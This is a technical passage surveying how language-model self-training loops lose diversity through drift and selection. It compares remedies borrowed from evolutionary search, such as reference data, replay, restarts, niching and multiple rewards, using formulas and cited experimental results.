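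Drift removes about 1/μ of the heterozygosity H per round. If m is small compared with μ, about 2m/μ of all pairs of training samples include an outside one. In the long run, the two samples in such a pair differ with probability H\*, the heterozygosity of the source. Diversity settles where the loss and the gain balance:

$$\frac{H}{\mu} = \frac{2m}{\mu}\,(H^*-H), \qquad\text{so}\qquad H = \frac{2m}{2m+1}\,H^*.$$

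One outside sample per round therefore keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%. The size of the self-generated set cancels out, because a larger set slows drift but dilutes the outside samples by the same factor. Gilestro's exact formula, which also holds for small sets, is

$$H = H^*\,\frac{m(2\mu+m-1)}{\mu+2\mu m+m^2}.$$

In the earlier example of a prompt with three correct methods, keeping four answers per round reduced heterozygosity to 24% of its starting value after five rounds. One new human answer per round would hold it at 62% in the long run, if people use the three methods in the same proportions as the starting model.

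Diversity takes a long time to fall to this level when the elite is large. If μ is 4,000 and m is 1, falling halfway takes about 900 rounds, so the formula matters mainly for prompts with few kept answers.

It also assumes new outside samples in every round, whereas a typical dataset has one human solution per problem, which developers use repeatedly. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyse a loop that adds the same real samples every time. If μ is large, their formula implies that the long-run level is lower by a further factor of 1 − 1/m:

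| Outside answers per round | Diversity kept with new answers each round | Diversity kept with the same answers each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 98.5% |

With a single repeated human solution, drift continues until the model produces only that solution.

Rare solutions need many more outside samples. If a solution makes up a fraction p of the outside source, m samples include it with probability of about $1-e^{-mp}$, which is 63% when m = 1/p. A solution that one person in a thousand uses therefore needs about a thousand human answers per round. Ten answers would include it in only 1% of rounds, although they preserve 95% of heterozygosity, a measure that gives little weight to rare solutions. The 1/p figure is a minimum, because a solution that appears only once in a large training set can easily be missing from the model's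 next batch of samples.

Gilestro also added real images to the training data of the image autoencoder that had collapsed from thirty kinds of digit to one. All thirty kinds survived when real images made up about 10% of each generation's data. A simulation with an exact refit and 200 samples per round needed only about 5%. Gilestro attributes the difference to the autoencoder's tendency to favor common kinds. Neither test included selection.

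### Mixing in reference data while selection continues

Ferbach and colleagues extended their analysis of selection to loops that mix in reference data, which can be human data or samples from the original model. If chosen outputs make up a share ρ of the training data, then with unlimited samples

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\rho)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \rho\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the selection factor defined earlier, not heterozygosity. The second term cannot be negative, so no output can fall below 1 − ρ times its reference probability.

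For example, best-of-4 with a reward model that always scores algebra higher almost eliminates trial and error in two rounds. If 10% of the training data were reference answers, half of them by trial and error, trial and error would stay at 5%. Ten reference answers among 4,000 self-generated ones would hold it at only about 0.1%. Protection from selection therefore depends on the share of outside data rather than the number of outside samples, which is what matters for protection from drift.

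Reference data also limits how common an output can become. Since $H_t(x)$ is always less than n, applying the equation repeatedly gives, for ρ below 1/n,

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} \le \frac{1-\rho}{1-n\rho}.$$

The KL divergence from the reference distribution therefore never exceeds the logarithm of the right-hand side. With groups of four and chosen outputs making up 20% of the training set, the limit is 1.39 nats, however many rounds follow. The condition is demanding, because for groups of this size the reference data must make up more than three quarters of the training set.

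If the loop starts from the reference distribution, the average reward still rises. Ferbach and colleagues prove that after any number of rounds

$$E_t[e^r] \ge E_{\text{ref}}[e^r] + \rho(1-\rho)^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain is often far below the actual one. In the earlier example with two good answers, A and B, and a worse answer C, suppose half of the training data comes from the starting model. The guaranteed increase in the average of $e^r$ is then 0.0075, but the average rises from 1.40 to 1.48. A, B and C settle at 36%, 12% and 52%. This is about what a single round without reference data would achieve, because the reference data keeps reintroducing C. Reference data without C would avoid this problem.

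In their image experiment, Ferbach and colleagues mixed real images with chosen outputs, which made up one third of the training data. The proportions of the ten classes stayed roughly even, whereas they had become increasingly uneven without real images. The average reward rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

### Keeping answers from earlier rounds

Many early studies of models trained on their own output replaced the training data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) compared this with adding each new batch to all the earlier data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories, then had each model generate the next batch of stories. When new batches replaced old ones, the models' error on held-out stories increased. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or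 fell. The larger dataset explained only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when each replacement set was as large as the accumulated one.

Accumulation works like PBIL with a falling ρ. In round t, the newest batch is only 1/t of the data, so drift removes a fraction $1/(\mu t^2)$ of the remaining variance. These losses shrink so quickly that some variety survives forever. If the first batch comes from the original source, the fraction that survives is

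$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{\mu t^2}\right) = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{\mu})}{\pi/\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

This is 64% for batches of four, 84% for batches of ten and 98% for batches of 100. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) quote the same expression for Gaussian models in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Drift can stay bounded without a constant share of real data, since the original batch's share falls towards zero here. *Position* (2025), a paper on the model-collapse debate, likewise calls a constant share sufficient but not necessary.

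*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that later work largely supports accumulation as a way to limit collapse. But in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, accumulation preserved variation in major features such as gender, while the model no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can also be worse than one trained only on real data. In best-of-n self-training, accumulation keeps mediocre early answers if the reward is graded. This is less of a problem with a reliable verifier, because all the retained answers are correct.

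The training set also grows every round, unless developers draw a fixed number of examples from it. Seddik and colleagues simulated fixed-size draws with only ten samples per round. When they drew from all earlier rounds, including the original data, only one of 100 runs lost all its variety within 500 rounds. Drawing only from the most recent rounds delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

The same is true of an EDA that keeps some old strings in a population of fixed size. Suppose it has 100 strings and replaces a random half of them each round. The formula in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* gives a loss of 0.5% of a neutral bit's variance from drawing the new strings. Discarding old strings at random removes another 0.25%. The total of 0.75% is lower than the 1% for full replacement, but the algorithm draws only half as many new strings, so it loses more variance per string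 drawn.

### Retained data and contraction

Accumulating data can keep a search moving on an endless slope. If a Gaussian search selects the best half of its samples each round and adds them to the data from earlier rounds, the mean passes the old limit of 2.0 initial standard deviations after about 25 rounds and keeps moving, but more and more slowly.

Keeping data from earlier rounds cannot prevent contraction when selection favors outputs close to a fixed target. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance of the accumulated data then falls to zero, though much more slowly than when each round's data replaces the last. For example, suppose the target is the mean of a Gaussian and selection keeps the nearest half of the samples. With replacement, the variance falls to 14% of its starting value in one round and to 2% in two. With accumulation, it takes about ten rounds to reach 14%. By then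 the original data is one eleventh of the total, and its share keeps falling.

Replaying old answers at a constant weight avoids this dilution. Moussa and colleagues collected correct queries from the base model for 1,000 of their 5,000 training questions. They then gave these queries 5% of the weight in the training objective throughout GRPO:

| Training | Pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts |
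|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary base-model samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of a set chosen for variety | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Training on the varied set first, then GRPO without replay | 68.5% | 3.0 |

The last row shows that the replay has to continue during training. A weight of 5% may be enough because these measures allow 128 attempts. If the model matched the mixture exactly, a strategy that the base model used 20% of the time could not fall below 1%, and 128 attempts would include it at least 72% of the time. The test questions were not in the replayed set, so shared parameters can spread the protection to other questions, just as they can spread the loss of diversity.

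### When outside data does not help

Outside data cannot preserve solutions that it doesn't contain. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and added the same number of real samples each round. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the samples came from that topic, but only 7% did when the samples were spread over all ten. A large collection of human mathematics solutions may therefore do little to preserve a rare method for a particular kind of problem.

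Data from a narrow source can even reduce diversity, because the model moves towards the source's range of outputs instead of returning to its own. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost diversity this way when it learned to imitate other models.

Several different models may be a better source of training data than one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) repeatedly trained groups of small models on their combined output, giving each model a separate part of the data. A single model with all the data predicted text best at first, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. This fits the idea that separate populations lose different solutions, though a solution that every model lacks would still be missing.

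The guarantee that an output keeps at least 1 − ρ of its reference probability holds only if the reference answers bypass selection. If developers instead pool human answers with the model's and keep only those with the highest reward, selection can eliminate the same methods again.

Outside data can also skew a verifier's choices when the verifier judges outputs against it. Qiao and colleagues tested this with image models and reference sets that covered the real data unevenly. They measured recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real images the model can reproduce. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, choosing the images closest to the centre of the reference set gave a recall of 0.35 after ten rounds, against 0.48 for random choice. The same rule gave higher recall than random choice on two other image sets, so an incomplete reference does not always reduce diversity.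 Combining information from several parties' reference sets gave higher recall than random choice on all three image sets.

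## Remedies from evolutionary search and their language-model counterparts

Each remedy in evolutionary search counters a particular kind of diversity loss. A larger elite slows drift but does not reduce contraction. Enlarging a Gaussian's spread keeps a contracting search moving without making its estimates less noisy. Most of these remedies have a rough equivalent in self-training, though there is much less evidence for the equivalents.

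### Larger and more even samples

The simplest remedy for drift is a larger elite, which requires proportionally more samples per round. In self-training, this means keeping more correct answers per prompt. None of the repeated-training experiments above varied the number of answers kept without also changing something else.

Branke and colleagues used permutation sampling to reduce drift without drawing more samples. If a bit's probability of being 1 is 0.3, an ordinary batch of 20 strings contains about six 1s at that position, but the number varies. Permutation sampling puts a 1 in exactly six randomly chosen strings, and chooses the strings separately for each position. On OneMax with 300 bits, λ = 20 and μ = 10, it raised the average best score from 241 to about 272. They recommend always using it because it adds almost no computation and does not bias bits toward 0 or 1.

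Permutation sampling removes the error from drawing the batch but not the error from choosing an elite. At λ = 20 and μ = 10, it removes about half of the drift. At λ = 100 and μ = 10, a neutral bit loses 10% of its variance per round, and drawing the batch accounts for only 1 percentage point of that loss. But if every sample survives, all the drift comes from drawing the batch, and permutation sampling would remove all of it except for rounding error. The idealised self-training loop reaches this state once every answer passes the verifier.

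A direct equivalent would coordinate the random numbers that choose the tokens. If a model starts 30% of its answers with "Let", coordination would make exactly six of 20 answers start that way. Liu and Han did the opposite by using shared seeds, which gave different texts the same random choices. Coordination becomes harder after the first few tokens, because positions in different answers are no longer comparable. None of the self-training studies above tried coordination.

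### Corrections to the refit

Branke and colleagues also tested four changes to UMDA's refit. The table shows the new probability of a 1 for a 100-bit problem with λ = 20, μ = 10 and an old probability of 0.5:

| Refit | 8 of 10 elite strings have a 1 | All 10 have a 1 | Fixation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 1 | Yes |
| Loss correction | 0.785 | 1 | Yes |
| Incremental Laplace (α = 2) | 0.71 | 0.86 | Yes, but later |
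| Laplace (α = 0.1) | 0.79 | 0.99 | No |
| Borders at 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | No |

Loss correction moves each probability towards 1/2 by enough to replace the variance that random selection removes on average, but it cannot undo an unlucky round. The incremental Laplace correction adds 2α imaginary strings from the old model to the elite, which is equivalent to a PBIL update with ρ = μ/(μ + 2α), or 0.71 here.

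All four beat the plain refit on OneMax, but only the methods with a minimum probability came very close to the perfect score. Only they reached about 80 on LeadingOnes. When Branke and colleagues halved the minimum to about 0.005, they found the optimum within 1,000 generations. Loss correction combined with borders did best overall, though it converged more slowly.

Setting a minimum probability for each bit value keeps introducing errors into good solutions. If each of the 300 bits in a OneMax string has a 1/300 chance of being wrong, 37% of new strings are perfect. If that chance is 1.9%, one of the settings tested, only 0.3% are.

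Long answers from a language model would suffer in the same way. Label smoothing, which gives every token a small share of the training target, resembles the Laplace correction. If 1% of the probability at each step went to random tokens, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would contain none. A minimum probability is useful mainly where the model chooses a method, because several continuations are sensible there.

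An entropy bonus, which increases the reward when the model's choices are less predictable, is a more flexible equivalent. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* notes that most work against diversity collapse changes the training objective, and lists several methods that preserve entropy. It also describes DPWriter, a creative-writing method whose reward includes a bonus for varied word sequences. But either bonus can reward varied wording as much as varied methods, so higher entropy alone would not show that more solutions had survived.

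### Restarting before drift sets in

It is hard to tell whether a probability rose through selection or luck, and it is unclear how to repair a model that has drifted. Zheng and Doerr therefore stop each run before serious drift is likely and restart with a larger population. Their smart-restart compact genetic algorithm begins with a population size of K = 2, allows $bK^2$ evaluations, then resets all probabilities and doubles K. The budget grows with $K^2$ because the time before drift does too.

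The recommended setting is b = 1/ln L, which is smaller for longer strings because more bits have to stay safe. Each run has four times the budget of the one before, so all the earlier runs together use at most a third of the current run's budget. On several standard problems, the restarting algorithm provably takes the same order of time as one with the best fixed population size, and the user doesn't need to know that size. In experiments it was somewhat slower than the best fixed setting but avoided the severe failures of small populations.

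A self-training version would run a few rounds, return to the original model and start again with more answers per prompt. Unlike restarting from the base model every round, this would let several rounds of selection build on each other. It would take far more compute than resetting a list of probabilities, and the base model may already lack variety. The studies above do not test such a schedule.

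Like any increase in sample size, such restarts would not help against contraction.

### Keeping a contracting search moving

When a Gaussian search on a slope keeps the best half of its samples and refits to them, each refit leaves 36% of the previous variance. Multiplying the fitted variance by 2.75 each round would restore it, and the mean would keep moving 0.80 standard deviations per round.

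A fixed variance multiplier can be too large near the optimum. With ten variables and samples centred on the best point, keeping the nearest half reduces each variable's variance to only 65% of its previous value, so multiplying it by 2.75 would make the population spread out instead of converging. Adaptive variance scaling avoids this by increasing the variance while the search is improving and letting it shrink otherwise.

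Bosman and colleagues found that scaling can still be inefficient when there are several variables. Selection narrows the elite along the slope but not across it. By the earlier calculation, a full-covariance Gaussian is about thirteen times as wide across the slope as along it after five rounds. Scaling widens the Gaussian in every direction, so most of the extra spread is across the slope.

Anticipated mean shift moves some new samples further in the direction the mean has just moved. On a slope these samples score well, so the next elite is more spread out in that direction. This improved on earlier EDAs that only scaled the variance. In self-training, developers could push the model's parameters further along the last round's change and add samples from the resulting model to the batch, though only the analogy supports this idea.

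Weaker selection also slows contraction, but it can make the search stop sooner, as the slope calculation showed. With a graded reward, reducing n from 16 to 4 only spreads the narrowing over more rounds, because two rounds of best-of-4 equal one of best-of-16. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) simulated a softer selection rule that favours better candidates without always picking the best. With 16 or 32 candidates per choice, diversity fell more gradually than with 256 or more, but the average reward also rose more slowly.

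### Temperature and its limits

The nearest equivalent of variance scaling in a language model is a higher sampling temperature. It can help with moderately rare solutions, but not with those whose probability has become negligible, because it also makes mistakes more likely.

Suppose a method begins with a token that has a one-in-a-million chance, and nearly all other answers begin the usual way. The method then needs 300 more tokens. At each of these steps, 100 wrong tokens have a one-in-a-million chance each. At temperature T, every one-in-a-million token rises to about $10^{-6/T}$ relative to the usual choice, so the probability of a complete correct answer is roughly

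$$10^{-6/T}\left(1+100\times 10^{-6/T}\right)^{-300}.$$

At T = 1.5, the opening token becomes 100 times as likely, but only 5% of the answers that begin with it are free of mistakes. The method works best at about T = 1.35, where it still succeeds only once in about 80,000 attempts. At T = 2, practically every answer contains a mistake.

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* compared sampling at a higher temperature with asking the model for different approaches. In one version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct listed several approaches to a programming problem. In the other, it built a tree of possible decisions and chose different paths through it. The model then solved the problem once by each approach, and training used these answers without the instruction that had prompted them. This added one planning call per problem.

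The training problems were ones that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. These are the average results on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks:

| Training answers per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent at temperature 1.5, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| 64 independent, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 6.5% |
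| 64 independent at temperature 1.5, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 from a decision tree, correct ones kept | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 from a list of approaches, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 from a list of approaches, wrong ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Asking for different approaches worked far better than a higher temperature or a larger sample. A language model can apparently name approaches that it would almost never choose unprompted, which a simple EDA cannot do. Listing approaches also gives the rarer ones more weight, unlike permutation sampling, which keeps every value at its current frequency.

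The result for wrong answers does not fit the idealised loop, in which refitting to wrong answers could not make correct ones more likely. The gain must have come from something the answers had in common, perhaps a tendency to consider less common algorithms. The comparison also covers only one round of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised pass@64 to 18.0% for the model trained on decision trees but lowered it to 16.0% for the one trained on lists, so a good start may not prevent a later loss of diversity.

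### Limiting competition between kinds

Niching methods make solutions compete mainly with others of the same kind, which stops one kind from taking over. One version, fitness sharing, divides each solution's score by the number of similar solutions, including itself. Suppose nine of ten correct answers use algebra and one uses trial and error. Dividing each answer's weight in the refit this way gives each approach half of the probability.

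This also makes drift much slower. With four kept answers per round, the chance that all four use the same method is 1/8, so a method disappears after about eight rounds on average. With 40 kept answers, the chance is about two in a trillion. A plain refit to 40 answers would still lose one method eventually.

Fitness sharing needs a reliable way to tell different methods apart. If a program counts trivial rewordings as different methods, the rewordings take up places in the elite. If the verifier passes an unusual wrong answer, sharing gives it as much weight as a common correct method. The closest test above is Moussa and colleagues' replay of old answers chosen for variety, but they did not select new answers this way.

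Developers can also cap the number of correct answers they train on per prompt, without knowing which methods the answers use. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, using a version of RAFT that drew new answers after every update. Average accuracy was 51.2% when the model trained on all correct answers and 67.2% when it trained on at most five per prompt. They attribute the difference to overfitting on easy examples, which supply more correct answers when there is no cap.

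A cap guards against contraction across prompts, as in the earlier algebra example, but it does not reduce drift. Cutting an easy prompt's elite from 16 answers to five would raise the diversity lost per exact refit from about 6% to 20%. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured accuracy, so their result does not show which solutions survived. The cap closed only part of the accuracy gap with GRPO, which also learned from wrong answers and reached 80.5%.

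### Selecting by more than one preference

Selecting training data with a single graded reward eventually eliminates all outputs except those it scores highest. Falahati and colleagues studied a loop that selects each output using one reward with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. If the two rewards give their highest scores to very different outputs and each selection is made from many candidates, selecting with the first reward nearly always yields one of its top-scoring outputs. These outputs then make up a fraction of about q of the next training set, even if their share had fallen to 1%, provided that some still appear among the candidates.

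The protection weakens when the rewards overlap. Let κ₁ be the most credit that the first reward gives to the second's favourites, as a fraction of what it gives to its own, and define κ₂ the other way round. If the share a of the first reward's favourites settles, it lies in the range

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \le a \le \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

With q = 0.5 and both fractions at 0.2, the range is 37.5% to 62.5%. If q is no larger than κ₁, the lower limit is zero and the outputs that score highest on the first reward may disappear.

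In an image experiment, two rewards each favoured a different one of ten image classes for 25 rounds. With equal weights, the entropy of the classes ended at 1.10 nats, against 0.03 with a single reward. With weights of 30% and 70%, it ended at only 0.04, although two classes in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.61. The reward weighted at 30% had almost no lasting effect, perhaps because the rewards overlapped or too few candidates from its class remained.

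Falahati and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on continuations chosen for helpfulness, safety or an equal mixture of the two. With the mixture, about 60% of two-word sequences in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for either reward alone. The mixture kept both rewards competitive.

Selecting with several rewards preserves variation only where the rewards disagree. When Falahati and colleagues selected images by two learned measures of quality but not a third, variation in the third fell to about the level seen with a single reward. If two rewards each rate algebraic and trial-and-error solutions equally, nothing prevents the balance between those methods from drifting.

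### Training several models

Evolutionary researchers also divide a population into groups that evolve separately. Suppose the correct methods for a problem have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and 40 answers are kept per round. A single model refitted to all 40 eventually produces only one method. Ten separate models that keep four answers each lose their variety much sooner, but they can settle on different methods. Across the group, 90% of the original expected heterozygosity remains permanently, and the rarest method survives in at least one model 65% of the time.

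Separation requires developers to store and run ten models, each with a narrow range. It also does little to prevent contraction, because selection pushes every model in the same direction unless several solutions are equally good.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested a related arrangement. With models of about 125 million parameters, groups of four did best over ten rounds. When the models had 350 million parameters, groups of 16, the largest tested, did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text hardly changed the best group size.

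These results support splitting the data but are weak evidence for separate populations. The experiment pooled all the models' outputs after every round and shared them out again, so no model evolved on its own. It also did not select among outputs, and perplexity does not measure how many solutions a model can produce. A closer test would keep the models apart for several rounds, apply a verifier, and count the correct methods across the group.
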